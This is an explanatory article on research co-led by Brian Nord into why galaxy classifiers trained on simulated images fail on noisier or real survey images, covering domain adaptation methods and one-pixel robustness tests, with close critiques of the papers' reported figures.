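# Brian Nord on robustness, domain shift and adversarial vulnerability in scientific machine learning

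## Galaxy classifiers and why they fail on unfamiliar images

Brian Nord is a cosmologist at Fermilab, the US national laboratory for particle physics, who works on machine learning for images of the sky. A University of Chicago profile describes Nord as an associate scientist at Fermilab, a co-leader of public engagement at the university's Kavli Institute for Cosmological Physics, and the leader of the Deep Skies Lab, a collaboration of astronomers and computer scientists. Much of Nord's research concerns strong gravitational lenses, which are galaxies or galaxy clusters so massive that they bend the light of objects behind them into arcs or multiple images.

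Nord also co-authored three papers that test whether neural networks trained to classify galaxies still work when the images change. The lead author of all three is Aleksandra Ćiprijanović, an astrophysicist who, according to the University of Chicago, heads Fermilab's Cosmic AI group. The first paper, *DeepMerge* (Ćiprijanović, Snyder and colleagues, 2020), lists Ćiprijanović as having built and tested the networks and analysed the data, and Nord as having contributed to the network's design, given scientific direction and managed the project. His part in the experiments was therefore mostly supervisory.

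### Why astronomers train networks on simulated galaxies

Astronomers sort galaxies by shape because shape reflects a galaxy's history. Spirals have flat discs with arms where new stars form. Ellipticals are smooth and rounded, with few young stars. Mergers are galaxies that are combining, which changes how fast they form stars and can turn one type of galaxy into another. A merger takes hundreds of millions of years, so astronomers can't watch one happen. Instead, they count many mergers at different stages and use the counts to test theories of how galaxies grow. Models predict that large mergers become steadily more common further back in time, but some surveys have found that the rate levels off or falls.

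Finding mergers by eye is slow and prone to predictable errors. Two unrelated galaxies can lie along the same line of sight, and two that are close may fly past each other without merging. An alternative is to reduce each galaxy to a few measurements, such as how concentrated or lopsided its light is, and set cut-offs by hand. Snyder, Rodriguez-Gomez and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Distant Galaxy Merger Classifications from Space Telescope Images*, showed that cut-offs on one or two such measurements miss most mergers. They did better with random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees (2,000 in this case), each built from five to ten measurements per galaxy.

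A convolutional neural network works directly from the pixels instead of from measurements, so nothing about the galaxy's shape is discarded beforehand. It applies small filters to the image in successive layers, and training adjusts the filters until the output matches the known labels. Once trained, it can process the output of a large survey quickly. Snyder and colleagues had considered working from pixels but decided against it, partly because a network might pick up subtle artefacts of the images instead of properties of the galaxies.

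Such training needs thousands of reliably labeled images, which simulations can provide for distant mergers but real observations cannot. A cosmological simulation follows gas, stars and dark matter through time and records which galaxies merged and when, so the labels come from that record rather than from someone's judgment of an image. Gravitational lens searches also need simulated images. In University of Chicago Magazine's *Distortion*, Nord explained that astronomers know of far too few real lenses to train a network, and that simulated ones can fool people who have studied lenses for decades.

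Simulated galaxy images may differ from real ones in ways that a person cannot see but that are enough to make a classifier fail. Speaking at the Harvard CfA (2021), an astrophysics centre, Ćiprijanović said that simulated galaxies differ from real ones because some of the physics is unknown and computers are too slow to simulate all of the rest without approximations. Researchers then add blur and noise to imitate a particular telescope, and that imitation is imperfect too.

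### Domains, errors and attacks

The labelled images a model trains on form the *source domain*, and the images it has to work on form the *target domain*. *DeepMerge II* (Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues, 2021) deals mainly with the case where the source is simulated galaxies and the target is unlabelled telescope images. *Domain shift* is a difference between the two domains that can make the trained model fail, for instance when the simulated galaxies have a clean background and the observed ones a grainy background. The problem is still open, and Ćiprijanović won a 2025 award from the US Department of Energy to build general software for it, according to Fermilab's *Early Career Award recipient Aleksandra Ćiprijanović aims to create universal AI analysis*.

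The failure is easiest to picture in *latent space*. Just before a network classifies an image, it has reduced the image to a list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in this space. Training places mergers in one region and non-mergers in another, with a boundary between them. In the Harvard talk, Ćiprijanović said that the points for a new kind of image can be shifted or rotated relative to the old ones. The boundary stays where it was, so a merger can end up on the non-merger side although nothing about the galaxy has changed. The later papers test a remedy called domain adaptation, which tries to align the two sets of points during training.

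Three scores describe how well a classifier does. Suppose a set of 100 galaxies contains 20 mergers, and a network flags 25 galaxies as mergers, 15 of them correctly. Its *precision*, the share of flagged galaxies that are mergers, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its *recall*, the share of mergers that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its *accuracy*, the share of all galaxies that it puts in the right class, is 85%. Accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. A network that flagged no galaxies in this set would still have an accuracy of 80%.

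*Robustness* is the degree to which a model's answers stay correct when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. A robust classifier should identify a spiral galaxy as a spiral whether a telescope has observed it for one year or for ten.

Domain shift, accidents and attacks change images in different ways and call for different tests. Domain shift affects a whole dataset. For example, the images of all the galaxies are noisier after one year of observing than they would be after ten. An accident affects a single image, as when a cosmic ray strikes the detector, a pixel dies or file compression alters a value. An attack also affects a single image, but somebody searches for a change that will produce a wrong answer, such as altering the one pixel that makes a network label a spiral as a merger. An ordinary dead pixel would do the same damage only if it happened to fall in the wrong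 place. *DeepAdversaries* (Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless uses one-pixel attacks as a stand-in for accidents in the handling of astronomical data.

The word "adversarial" has two unrelated uses in this work. An adversarial attack is a change to an image, chosen to make a classifier misclassify it. Domain-adversarial training is a form of domain adaptation in which one part of a network learns to prevent another part from distinguishing source images from target images. Here "adversarial" refers to the competition between the two parts during training, which doesn't involve tampering with images.

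### The DeepMerge experiment

In the 2020 paper, Ćiprijanović and colleagues set out to find mergers, not to study domain shift. They took their galaxies from Illustris-1, a cosmological simulation, at redshift 2. Redshift measures how far the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light, and a value of 2 corresponds to about ten billion years ago, when galaxies were forming stars at close to their highest rate. They counted a galaxy as a merger if the simulation recorded a merging event within 250 million years before or after the moment of the image, with the smaller partner at least a tenth as massive as the larger.

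The simulation provided 2,233 galaxies at that moment. Viewing them from four sides gave 8,930 usable images, each in two of the Hubble Space Telescope's colour filters. Only 1,624 of the images showed mergers, so the team added flipped and rotated copies of these until it had 8,120 merger images and 7,306 non-merger images. It then made two versions of the collection. One, which the paper calls "pristine", had only the Hubble telescope's blur. The other also had random noise like that of the night sky.

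The network was small, with three convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones, and training took about 18 hours on a desktop computer. The team trained it separately on each version of the images, setting aside a fifth for testing, then also tested each trained network on the other version.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pristine | Pristine | 79% | 81% | 80% |
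| Noisy | Noisy | 76% | 77% | 78% |
| Pristine | Noisy | 47% | 74% | 3% |
| Noisy | Pristine | 56% | 55% | 98% |

On familiar images the network beat the random forests of Snyder and colleagues, whose precision and recall at this redshift were both about 70% on a balanced sample, though the two tests differed. The network's task was harder in one respect, because its images included faint galaxies for which the shape measurements had failed, while the random forests had worked only with fairly massive galaxies that stood out well from the noise. But the team treated the four views of each galaxy as separate objects and split the data by image rather than by galaxy, so the same galaxy could appear in both training and testing. This may have inflated the network's 79%, which was also the top of the range (76 to 79%) when the team repeated the experiment with different random splits.

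Precision would also be lower on a natural sample. Fewer than one image in five showed a merger before the team added copies. At that proportion and with the same error rates, a little under half of the galaxies the network flagged would be mergers.

The results in the last two rows of the table led to the later papers. Both accuracies are near 50%, which is what guessing would achieve on a set with roughly equal classes. The two versions had the same galaxies and labels and differed only in noise. A network trained on noisy images classified them with 76% accuracy, so enough information about the mergers survived the noise, but the network trained on pristine images could not use it.

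Its errors were also heavily one-sided. With a recall of 3%, it put almost every image in the non-merger class, flagging roughly 2% of the test images as mergers when more than half showed them. An astronomer who used it to count mergers would have concluded that they hardly ever happen. The network trained on noisy images made the opposite error and flagged over 90% of the pristine images as mergers.

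The network trained on pristine images failed more severely than the one trained on noisy images. The area under the curve is the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen merger higher than a randomly chosen non-merger, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The network trained on pristine images scored 0.53 on noisy ones, so it had lost nearly all ability to tell the classes apart. The network trained on noisy images scored 0.79 on pristine ones. It still ranked most mergers above most non-mergers, and much of its poor accuracy came from a misplaced cut-off. Another network trained on noisy images, using a different random split of the data, reached 74% accuracy on pristine ones. *DeepMerge II* later states that networks trained on one version "cannot classify the other dataset at all", which is fair for training without noise but too strong for training with it.

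Ćiprijanović and colleagues suggested that the asymmetry arises because a network trained on noiseless images can rely on faint structure that noise hides, while one trained on noisy images has to learn coarser features present in both versions. They also mapped which regions of an image most affected the output. For mergers, these were large, irregular areas at the edges of galaxies in pristine images and more compact areas in noisy ones. The maps fit the explanation, but the team did not test it directly.

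The paper diagnosed the problem but did not use domain adaptation to address it. It proposed that as the next step, first between pristine and noisy images and then between simulated and real ones.

### The same trouble between EAGLE and the Sloan survey

A separate group had already found a similar failure using a different network, a different simulation and real photographs. In *Identifying Galaxy Mergers in Observations and Simulations with Deep Learning* (2019), Pearson, Wang and colleagues trained one network on Sloan Digital Sky Survey images of nearby galaxies and another, of the same design, on images of galaxies from the EAGLE simulation. They had adjusted the simulated images to Sloan's resolution, brightness and blur and placed them on real Sloan backgrounds. They then had each network classify the other's images.

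The network trained on Sloan images classified 91.5% of Sloan galaxies correctly but only 53.0% of simulated ones, where guessing would give 50%. The network trained on EAGLE scored 64.6% on Sloan galaxies. *DeepMerge II* cites these results as accuracies of 53 to 65% outside the training domain, but only the Sloan network's accuracy fell sharply. The EAGLE network scored only 65.2% on its own simulated galaxies, so it lost almost nothing on real ones. The same design reached 88% on EAGLE images that the team had not yet dimmed, blurred and set against a noisy sky.

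The cause of the collapse is also less certain than in DeepMerge, because the two sets differed in what counted as a merger. People had picked out the Sloan mergers by eye, which favours conspicuous ones. The EAGLE mergers came from the simulation's records and included many that looked like a single undisturbed galaxy. A network trained on obvious mergers would miss those even if the two sets of images matched, and the network trained on Sloan images found only 39% of the EAGLE mergers. *Galaxy Merger Rates up to z ∼ 3* (2020) says Pearson and colleagues concluded that simulated mergers have different shapes from real ones. They were more guarded than that, and mainly suspected the step in which they rescaled each simulated galaxy to a new distance, which could leave it up to two times too small. DeepMerge avoids both complications, since its two sets show the same galaxies at the same size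 and with the same labels.

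## Training a classifier to work on two kinds of images

Domain adaptation trains a network so that one decision boundary works for both source and target images, and it needs labels only for the source images.

Ordinary training minimises a classification loss. For each image, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A merger that the network rates 90% likely to be a merger costs 0.11, and one that it rates 10% likely costs 2.3. Domain adaptation adds a second term:

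total loss = classification loss + λ × domain penalty

Each training step takes a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images, and the same layers map both to points in latent space. The classification loss uses only the source points, while the penalty uses both sets and is large when they occupy different regions. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a weighted sum of the two terms. Mapping every image to a single point would remove the penalty, but the classification loss prevents this because the network could no longer tell the classes apart. The number λ sets the balance between the terms, and a poor choice can leave the network classifying badly or the two sets of points in different regions.

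### Maximum mean discrepancy

One such penalty, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the similarities within each set of points with the similarities between the sets. A function called a kernel scores the similarity of two points. The Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2w²), gives 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width w. If s and s′ are source points, t and t′ are target points, and E means the average over pairs, the penalty is

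E[k(s, s′)] − 2E[k(s, t)] + E[k(t, t′)]

Strictly speaking, this is the square of the MMD.

Suppose the latent space is a line, the width is 1, the source points are at 0 and 1, and the target points are at 3 and 4. If we include each point's pairing with itself, the average similarity is 0.803 within each set and 0.039 between the two sets. The penalty is 0.803 − 2 × 0.039 + 0.803, or 1.53. If training moves the target points to 0.5 and 1.5, the average similarity between the sets rises to 0.743 and the penalty falls to 0.12.

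With a kernel this narrow, moving the target points out to 10 and 11 would raise the penalty only to 1.61. Once the sets are far apart, the penalty hardly changes with distance, so it does little to guide training. With a wider kernel, the penalty would still change at that range but would miss fine differences. In *DeepMerge II*, Ćiprijanović and colleagues therefore combined several Gaussian kernels of different widths.

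MMD also doesn't use class labels. Suppose a source merger is at 0 and a source non-merger at 1, while a target non-merger is at 0 and a target merger at 1. The source and target points coincide, so the penalty is zero, but a classifier trained on the source would get both target galaxies wrong.

### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training replaces the formula with a second classifier. A feature extractor turns images into points in latent space. A label predictor then labels each point as merger or non-merger, and a domain classifier labels it as source or target.

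A gradient reversal layer sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. Training works backwards through a network, calculating how each layer's weights should change to reduce the loss. The reversal layer passes features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the correction sent back to the feature extractor. The domain classifier therefore learns to separate source from target, while the feature extractor learns to make that separation harder. If this succeeds, the domain classifier does no better than chance, and the label predictor has to use features that both domains share.

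Adversarial training is hard to balance. Ćiprijanović and colleagues found that the domain classifier often ended up assigning every image to one domain, even while the label predictor was doing well. They sometimes had to set the domain classifier's learning rate to a small fraction of the rate used for the rest of the network.

### From clean simulations to noisy ones

The first test used the distant Illustris galaxies on which the original DeepMerge network had failed, with a third colour filter added. The networks were trained on labelled pristine images, the source, and unlabelled noisy images, the target. Nord was the last author of both papers that report the test, and *DeepMerge II* credits him with supervision and with work on the concept and methods. The team tried the small DeepMerge network, which has about 175,000 adjustable weights, and a version of ResNet18, a standard image-recognition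 network, with about 22 million weights.

| Network | Training | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMerge | No adaptation | 85% | 58% | 8% |
| DeepMerge | MMD | 87% | 77% | 72% |
| DeepMerge | Adversarial | 87% | 79% | 81% |
| ResNet18 | No adaptation | 81% | 60% | 31% |
| ResNet18 | MMD | 90% | 74% | 74% |
| ResNet18 | MMD with extra penalties | 89% | 75% | 78% |
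| ResNet18 | Adversarial | 92% | 72% | 71% |

The extra penalties pull each class into a tighter cluster. They helped ResNet18 slightly when combined with MMD but made adversarial training worse for both networks.

The 58% accuracy in the first row does not fit the recall beside it. About 53% of the images showed mergers, so a network that found 8% of them and raised almost no false alarms would have an accuracy of about 52%. *Domain adaptation techniques for improved cross-domain study of galaxy mergers*, a shorter workshop paper by Ćiprijanović, Jenkins and colleagues (2020), gives that figure, and its other accuracies match the table almost exactly. Averages over ten random seeds, which change the shuffling of the images and the network's starting weights, are a safer guide. The DeepMerge network averaged 57% on the target images without adaptation, 77% with MMD and 79% with adversarial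 training. The unadapted result varied by about 5 percentage points between seeds, and the adapted results by about 1 or less.

Adaptation therefore gained 20 to 22 points and did about as well as training with labels would have. The original DeepMerge network reached 76% on noisy images when trained on labelled ones, although it had one fewer filter.

Some of the improvement may come from better tuning. Forcing a network to ignore features found only in the source images should lower its accuracy on those images, but ResNet18's rose by 11 points. Ćiprijanović and colleagues suggested that the penalty also prevents overfitting, and acknowledged that they had not searched for the best training settings for the unadapted networks. The test was also easy for adaptation, because the two domains contained the same galaxies in the same proportions.

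Heat maps of the regions that most influenced the DeepMerge network support the team's explanation of the original failure. On an example merger, the unadapted network relied on the galaxy's faint outskirts in the pristine image and on the noise in the noisy one. With MMD, it relied in both images on the bright centre, which noise does not hide.

### From simulations to Sloan photographs

The second test in *DeepMerge II* was much closer to what astronomers need. The source images showed nearby galaxies from the final snapshot of the Illustris simulation, processed to look like Sloan images. The target images showed real Sloan galaxies classified by Galaxy Zoo volunteers.

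The simulation stops at that moment, so it has no record of mergers about to happen, and Ćiprijanović and colleagues could use only galaxies that had just merged. They found only 44, compared with 5,625 non-mergers. To match them, they kept the 310 Sloan mergers that volunteers had placed at the same late stage. They then rotated, mirrored and zoomed the images to expand each group to 3,000, which meant about 68 versions of each simulated merger. The groups also looked different, because most of the Sloan mergers had two bright cores, while many of the simulated ones had already settled into a single galaxy.

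Without adaptation, the DeepMerge network was 92% accurate on the simulated images and 50% accurate on the Sloan images. MMD alone raised the Sloan figure to 53%, and adversarial training did no better than guessing. The team then tried transfer learning, starting from the weights of a network already trained to classify the distant mergers. Combining this with MMD raised accuracy on the Sloan images to 69% but lowered it on the simulated ones to 83%.

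The 69% comes from a single seed. Over ten seeds the average was 62%, compared with 55% for MMD alone and 50% without adaptation, so the average gain was 12 points, not the 19 the paper emphasises. The team also reported no result for transfer learning without MMD, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from MMD.

Even 69% accuracy would be of little use for finding mergers. At that accuracy, the network flagged 74% of the mergers but also 37% of the non-mergers. If mergers were as rare in the sky as they are in the simulation, fewer than 2 in 100 flagged galaxies would be mergers.

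The same network scored 96% when the team trained it on labelled Sloan images, so the images themselves were not the obstacle. That figure is probably too high, because the paper describes making the extra copies before dividing the images into training and test sets, so versions of one galaxy could appear in both. The same problem affects the 92% on simulated images, but it can hardly explain the whole gap between 96% and 62%.

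The heat maps were consistent with the scores. On simulated images, the network linked mergers with a galaxy's outskirts and non-mergers with its centre. On Sloan images, the unadapted network reversed this pattern, but the adapted one followed it.

Ćiprijanović and colleagues warned of *negative transfer*, in which what a network learns from the source makes it perform worse on the target. Their own failure was milder, since MMD alone helped little but did not reduce accuracy. They advised making simulated images as realistic as possible before adaptation.

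The team trained the classifier without Sloan labels, but needed those labels to balance the two classes and to find that one method worked where the others had failed. An astronomer with an unlabelled survey could not balance the classes this way or check which method worked.

### When the two surveys contain different classes

The MMD penalty pushes the whole target set to coincide with the whole source set. If the target contains gravitational lenses and the source has none, the penalty falls when the lenses move among the ordinary galaxies, where the classifier will mislabel them. Unequal class proportions cause a similar problem. If half the source images show mergers but only one in a hundred target images does, the sets can coincide only if many target non-mergers move into the merger region.

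Ćiprijanović, Lewis and colleagues, including Nord, tried to avoid this in *DeepAstroUDA* (2023) by aligning similar images instead of whole datasets. Their method compares the network's outputs for pairs of images. If the network ranks the most likely classes in the same order for both images, the method treats them as the same class and trains the network to give them more similar outputs.

A second penalty handles unknown classes using entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probability. With nine known classes, entropy is near 0 when one class has almost all the probability and reaches its maximum of 2.2 when all nine are equally likely. The method starts with a boundary at half the maximum. It pushes target images with entropy well below the boundary towards the known classes and those with entropy well above it away from them. The penalty does not apply to images within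 a margin of the boundary. Whenever training stalls, an automatic tuner adjusts the boundary and the margin.

The team tested the method on three pairs of datasets, each with a class that appeared only in the target:

| Source | Target | Unknown class | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y10 | Y1 | Mergers | 36% | 74% |
| Sloan | DECaLS, a deeper survey | Lenses | 43% | 79% |
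| Sloan, ordinary depth | Sloan, deep strip | Lenses | 43% | 81% |

Y10 and Y1 are simulated images with the noise expected after ten years and one year of observing by the Rubin Observatory in Chile. The accuracies are averages over five seeds, and results varied widely between seeds. On DECaLS, for instance, the standard deviation was 32 points without adaptation and 10 points with it.

The method recognised almost 90% of the lenses in DECaLS without having seen a labelled one. Lenses made up at least 5% of that target set, but they are far rarer in the sky. Some of the volunteers' labels also looked wrong to the team, including one that marked an object as a lens when the network had classified it as an ordinary edge-on galaxy.

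### Reducing the tuning

Most adaptation methods require a long search for good settings, and settings that suit one pair of datasets may fail on another. Pandya, Patel and colleagues, including Nord and Ćiprijanović, automated much of this search in *SIDDA* (2025).

They replaced MMD with the Sinkhorn divergence, which is based on the least movement needed to bring one set of points onto the other. In the example on the line, moving the source points from 0 and 1 to 3 and 4 shifts each by 3, and moving them to 10 and 11 shifts each by 10. This movement keeps growing with distance, whereas the Gaussian penalty levels off.

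The network also learns the balance between its two tasks. The total loss is

classification loss/(2η₁²) + domain penalty/(2η₂²) + log|η₁η₂|

where training adjusts η₁ and η₂ along with the network's other weights. Without the last term, the network could lower the total simply by making both η values enormous. Some manual choices remain. Pandya and colleagues set a limit on the ratio of the two values, and for each dataset they chose how long to train on classification alone before adding the penalty.

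They tested SIDDA on real galaxies in six classes, with Sloan images as the source and newer, deeper images from the DESI Imaging Surveys as the target. With SIDDA, an ordinary convolutional network improved from 70.7% to 77.5% on the target. An equivariant network, designed around the fact that a galaxy's type does not depend on its orientation, improved from 79.5% to 83.1%. Even without SIDDA, the equivariant network did better than the ordinary one with it, so a design suited to the data can matter as much as the penalty.

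SIDDA also beat MMD on noisy images of handwritten digits, by 76% to 69% with the ordinary network and 88% to 73% with the equivariant one. The comparison may be unfair to MMD, because Pandya and colleagues used one kernel of fixed width instead of a mixture like the one in *DeepMerge II*.

SIDDA worked less well when the domains differed more. When it was used to adapt an ordinary network between optical and radar images of the ground, target accuracy rose only from 31% to 37%, and source accuracy fell from 76% to 71%. Unlike DeepAstroUDA, SIDDA requires both datasets to contain the same classes.

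### Real surveys and pretrained models

Newer work without Nord has transferred a classifier from simulations to Sloan images much more successfully than *DeepMerge II* did, though on a different task. In *From Simulations to Surveys*, Brauer, Dash and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort galaxies into ellipticals, spirals and irregulars, using 3,232 galaxies from the TNG50 simulation, and tested it on 6,416 Sloan galaxies. Without adaptation, accuracy on the Sloan galaxies was 46.8%. It rose to 87.3% with a penalty that gives extra weight to the worst-matched galaxies, and to 86.5% with domain-adversarial training.

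Accuracy overstates how well the classifier did, because most of the galaxies were spirals. The macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall and counts every class equally, rose from 0.30 to only 0.63, and Brauer and colleagues listed the rare irregular class among the things to improve. After adaptation, the source and target points were almost impossible to tell apart, which shows that a model can mix the domains well and still classify some classes poorly. The work is preparation for Rubin, but like DeepAstroUDA it has not been tested on real Rubin images.

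Another approach is to start from a network already trained on real surveys. Lines, Collett and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). From simulations to sky*, used Zoobot, a network pretrained on about 100 million Galaxy Zoo classifications from several surveys. They trained it further on simulated examples to find gravitational lenses, then tested it on real images from the Euclid space telescope.

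Pretraining did not close the gap between the network's performance on simulated and real images. On simulated images, the network found up to 92% of lenses with no false alarms. On real images, when the team set the cut-off so that the network found half the lenses, only 24% of the galaxies it flagged were lenses. The team did not run a version without pretraining, so the result does not show how much wider the gap would have been.

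Noise and blur were probably not the main cause, because the simulated lenses were made by adding artificial arcs to real Euclid images of galaxies. But many simulated lenses had bright, complete rings, while most real ones had fainter, broken arcs. The labels also differed, since simulated lenses were lenses by construction, while experts judged which real galaxies were lenses.

Real labelled examples helped far more than pretraining alone. Lines and colleagues added about 400 real lenses, in several rotations, and roughly 100,000 real non-lenses to the training set. At the cut-off where the classifier found half the lenses, precision rose from 24% to 84%. Most of the overall improvement came from adding the real lenses. Training on real images alone worked better than training on simulations alone, and combining them worked best. The test set held only about 100 lenses, so the exact figures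 are uncertain. Training on lenses that earlier networks found could also make new networks miss the same kinds of lenses the earlier ones missed.

The team left domain-adversarial training on Euclid images to future work. The problem of unequal proportions would be extreme there, because the search had found only about one lens for every 2,200 galaxies, while the simulated training set contained more lenses than non-lenses.

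General-purpose models may be another option. *Vision-Language Model Ensembles Achieve Human-Expert Accuracy for Galaxy Merger Classification* (2026) reports expert-level results from models that handle both images and text, but it used mock galaxy images, and success on those does not show that a model will work on a real survey.

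## How small image changes flip a classification

Observational noise slightly changes every pixel of an image, while a cosmic ray can greatly change one pixel. In *DeepAdversaries* (preprint 2021, journal version 2022), Ćiprijanović and colleagues tested galaxy classifiers against both kinds of change, and whether domain adaptation protects against them. Nord, one of nine authors, contributed to the concept and methods, supervised, and edited the text. Ćiprijanović and Diana Kafkes ran the analysis and wrote the first draft.

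### Why test for accidents with an attack

Even without an attacker, cosmic rays, detector faults and file compression can corrupt a pixel in a telescope image. *Robustness of deep learning algorithms in astronomy* (Ćiprijanović, Perdue and colleagues, 2021), a workshop version of the study, treats the one-pixel attack as the worst case of such errors. If a thorough search finds no pixel that changes the answer, accidental damage to one pixel should be harmless too. A successful search shows that a damaging pixel exists, but not how often an accident would hit it.

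The team had reason to expect success. It cites experiments by Su and colleagues in which changing one pixel flipped the classification of about 68% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small photographs, and about 16% of those in ImageNet, whose photographs are larger.

### Ten years of noise and one

The galaxies came from IllustrisTNG100, a successor to the Illustris simulation, and included 14,312 spirals, 8,151 ellipticals and 2,542 mergers. The team added four flipped or rotated copies of each merger, which brought the mergers to 12,710 images and the full set to about 35,000. It then split the images at random, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

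*DeepAdversaries* labels each galaxy using two measurements of its light, so "merger" means something different here than in the first DeepMerge paper, which took its labels from the simulation's history. The Gini coefficient, G, is high when a few pixels hold most of the light, and M20 describes how widely the brightest fifth of the light is spread. A galaxy counts as a merger if it lies above the line G = −0.14 × M20 + 0.33, and another line divides spirals from ellipticals. A tiny change in either measurement could move a galaxy close to one of these lines into a different class, so some labels would be hard for any network to reproduce.

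Each image has a one-year (Y1) and a ten-year (Y10) version. Ten years of observing collects ten times as much light, but the random noise grows only about threefold, so a galaxy stands out from the noise roughly three times as clearly in Y10. Both versions have the same kind of noise and the same model of the telescope's blur. Real surveys usually differ from each other by more than this.

The team trained two networks: ConvNet, which has three convolutional layers and 1.2 million adjustable weights, and a version of ResNet18 with 11.2 million. Both reduce an image to 256 numbers before classifying it. The team trained each network once on labelled Y10 images alone, and once with unlabelled Y1 images and an MMD penalty added. A real survey would have its Y1 images first. The team writes in the workshop paper that the method should also work from Y1 to Y10, but did not test this.

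| Network | Training | Y10 accuracy | Y1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | No adaptation | 72% | 43% |
| ResNet18 | MMD | 82% | 66% |
| ConvNet | No adaptation | 70% | 48% |
| ConvNet | MMD | 69% | 57% |

Calling every galaxy a spiral would give an accuracy of 41%, so the unadapted ResNet18 had learned almost nothing useful for classifying Y1 images. It classified 88% of a random sample of 250 Y1 images as mergers. Ćiprijanović and colleagues describe all of these classifications as errors, which can't be right, because more than a third of the test images do show mergers. The first DeepMerge network made the opposite mistake on noisy images, missing nearly every merger. An astronomer therefore can't correct a merger count by assuming that unfamiliar noise always biases it in the same direction.

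Adaptation raised Y1 accuracy by 23 percentage points for ResNet18 and 9 for ConvNet. All the training runs used the same random seed. In the similar noise test in *DeepMerge II*, the unadapted network's accuracy varied by about 5 points between seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain ResNet18's gain, but ConvNet's is less certain. The team did not train a network on labelled Y1 images, so it is unclear how much better than 66% a network could do at that noise level.

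### Why accuracy rose on the source images too

With adaptation, ConvNet's accuracy on Y10 fell by one point, but ResNet18's rose by 10. As in *DeepMerge II*, Ćiprijanović and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing overfitting. They stop training early to keep a large network from memorising its images, and the penalty lets them train for longer before that happens.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. The team also lowered the weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small and likewise discourages memorising, from 0.001 without adaptation to 0.0001 with it. If the higher value was limiting ResNet18's accuracy, lowering it could have helped even without adaptation. In the later SIDDA experiments, Pandya and colleagues used the same weight decay with and without adaptation and averaged over three seeds. With adaptation,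 accuracy on source images rose by about 1 point at most and sometimes fell. Those experiments used different data and a different penalty, but the results suggest that some of ResNet18's 10-point gain came from the settings.

The merger copies are another problem, because the team made them before splitting the data. With five versions of each merger and 70% of all images used for training, about 99% of the merger images in the test set would have had another version of the same galaxy in the training set. Mergers made up over a third of the test set, so the accuracies are probably too high. This affects every row of the table, but perhaps not equally, since a network that trains longer has more chance to memorise particular galaxies.

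### Searching for the worst pixel

The attack uses differential evolution to choose which pixel to change and what values to give it. It starts with a set of candidate changes, tries each on the image, and records how much probability the network assigns to a chosen wrong class. It then generates new candidates from the old ones and compares each with its "parent", keeping whichever raises that probability more. The search needs only the network's outputs, not its weights. Ćiprijanović and colleagues allowed up to 80 rounds per image and did not limit how much the single pixel could change.

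The search takes a lot of computing, so they tried it on only 150 test images. Even after adaptation, it flipped ResNet18's classification of at least 136 of them (91%). According to the workshop paper, it flipped 136 with adaptation and 136 without. The journal paper is less clear, since in one place it gives 136 as the number of images that flipped under both kinds of training. For ConvNet, 134 images flipped under both kinds of training.

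Even the 91% is hard to interpret, because the paper does not explain how the team counted images that the model had already misclassified. The unadapted ResNet18 got 28% of Y10 images wrong before they were altered, so a random sample of 150 should include about 42 of them.

Without adaptation, ResNet18 correctly classified the clean image of one spiral galaxy, but it classified the Y1 version as a merger and the version with one changed pixel as an elliptical. With adaptation, it classified the Y1 version correctly, but changing one pixel could still make it classify the galaxy as an elliptical.

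The team reports that the search needed more rounds after adaptation. This would be fairly direct evidence of greater robustness, but the team does not give the numbers. Its main evidence is the distance in latent space between the original image and the altered one.

| Network | Change to the image | Mean distance, no adaptation | Mean distance, MMD | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | One pixel | 16.8 | 38.1 | 2.3 times |
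| ResNet18 | Y10 to Y1 | 20.2 | 29.7 | 1.5 times |
| ConvNet | One pixel | 3.1 | 4.1 | 1.3 times |
| ConvNet | Y10 to Y1 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 1.2 times |

Ćiprijanović and colleagues reason that if flipped images end up further from where they started, the region of the wrong class must be further away, so an accidental change is less likely to push an image into it. They conclude that adaptation made the networks more robust to pixel errors.

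### Latent distance as a measure of robustness

That conclusion holds only if the latent spaces of ResNet18 with and without adaptation share a scale. The team declines to compare ConvNet's distances with ResNet18's because the two networks have different latent spaces. But the two versions of ResNet18 were also trained separately, and the paper does not consider whether their scales match.

Distances in the latent space need not match the network's vulnerability to a changed pixel. If someone doubled all 256 numbers for every image and halved the weights that the final layer applies to them, every latent distance would double, but the network's answers, probabilities and vulnerability would stay exactly the same. Ordinary training can also stretch the space. Weaker weight decay permits larger weights, which tend to spread the points out, and the adapted network was trained with weaker weight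 decay.

The distance between Y10 and Y1 versions of the same galaxy grew by about half, although adaptation is supposed to bring the two datasets together. Ćiprijanović and colleagues attribute this to the Y1 images, which had been bunched near the mergers and then spread out to their correct classes. A general stretching of the space would have the same effect. Relative to the Y10 to Y1 distance, the one-pixel distance grew by a factor of about 1.5 for ResNet18 and 1.1 for ConvNet. This correction is crude because adaptation acts directly on the gap between Y10 and Y1. The typical distance between unaltered galaxies of different classes would be a better baseline, but the team does not report it.

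Even on a shared scale, a longer distance could mean that a network is less robust. Robustness depends on how much an image has to change before its classification changes. The attack changed one pixel in both cases, but that change moved the image's point 2.3 times as far in the adapted network. If the boundary is twice as far away but each pixel change also moves the point twice as far, the network is no harder to fool. The high flip rate after adaptation is consistent with this. The measured distance can also be longer than the distance to the boundary, because it extends to the altered image's point, which may be well past the boundary.

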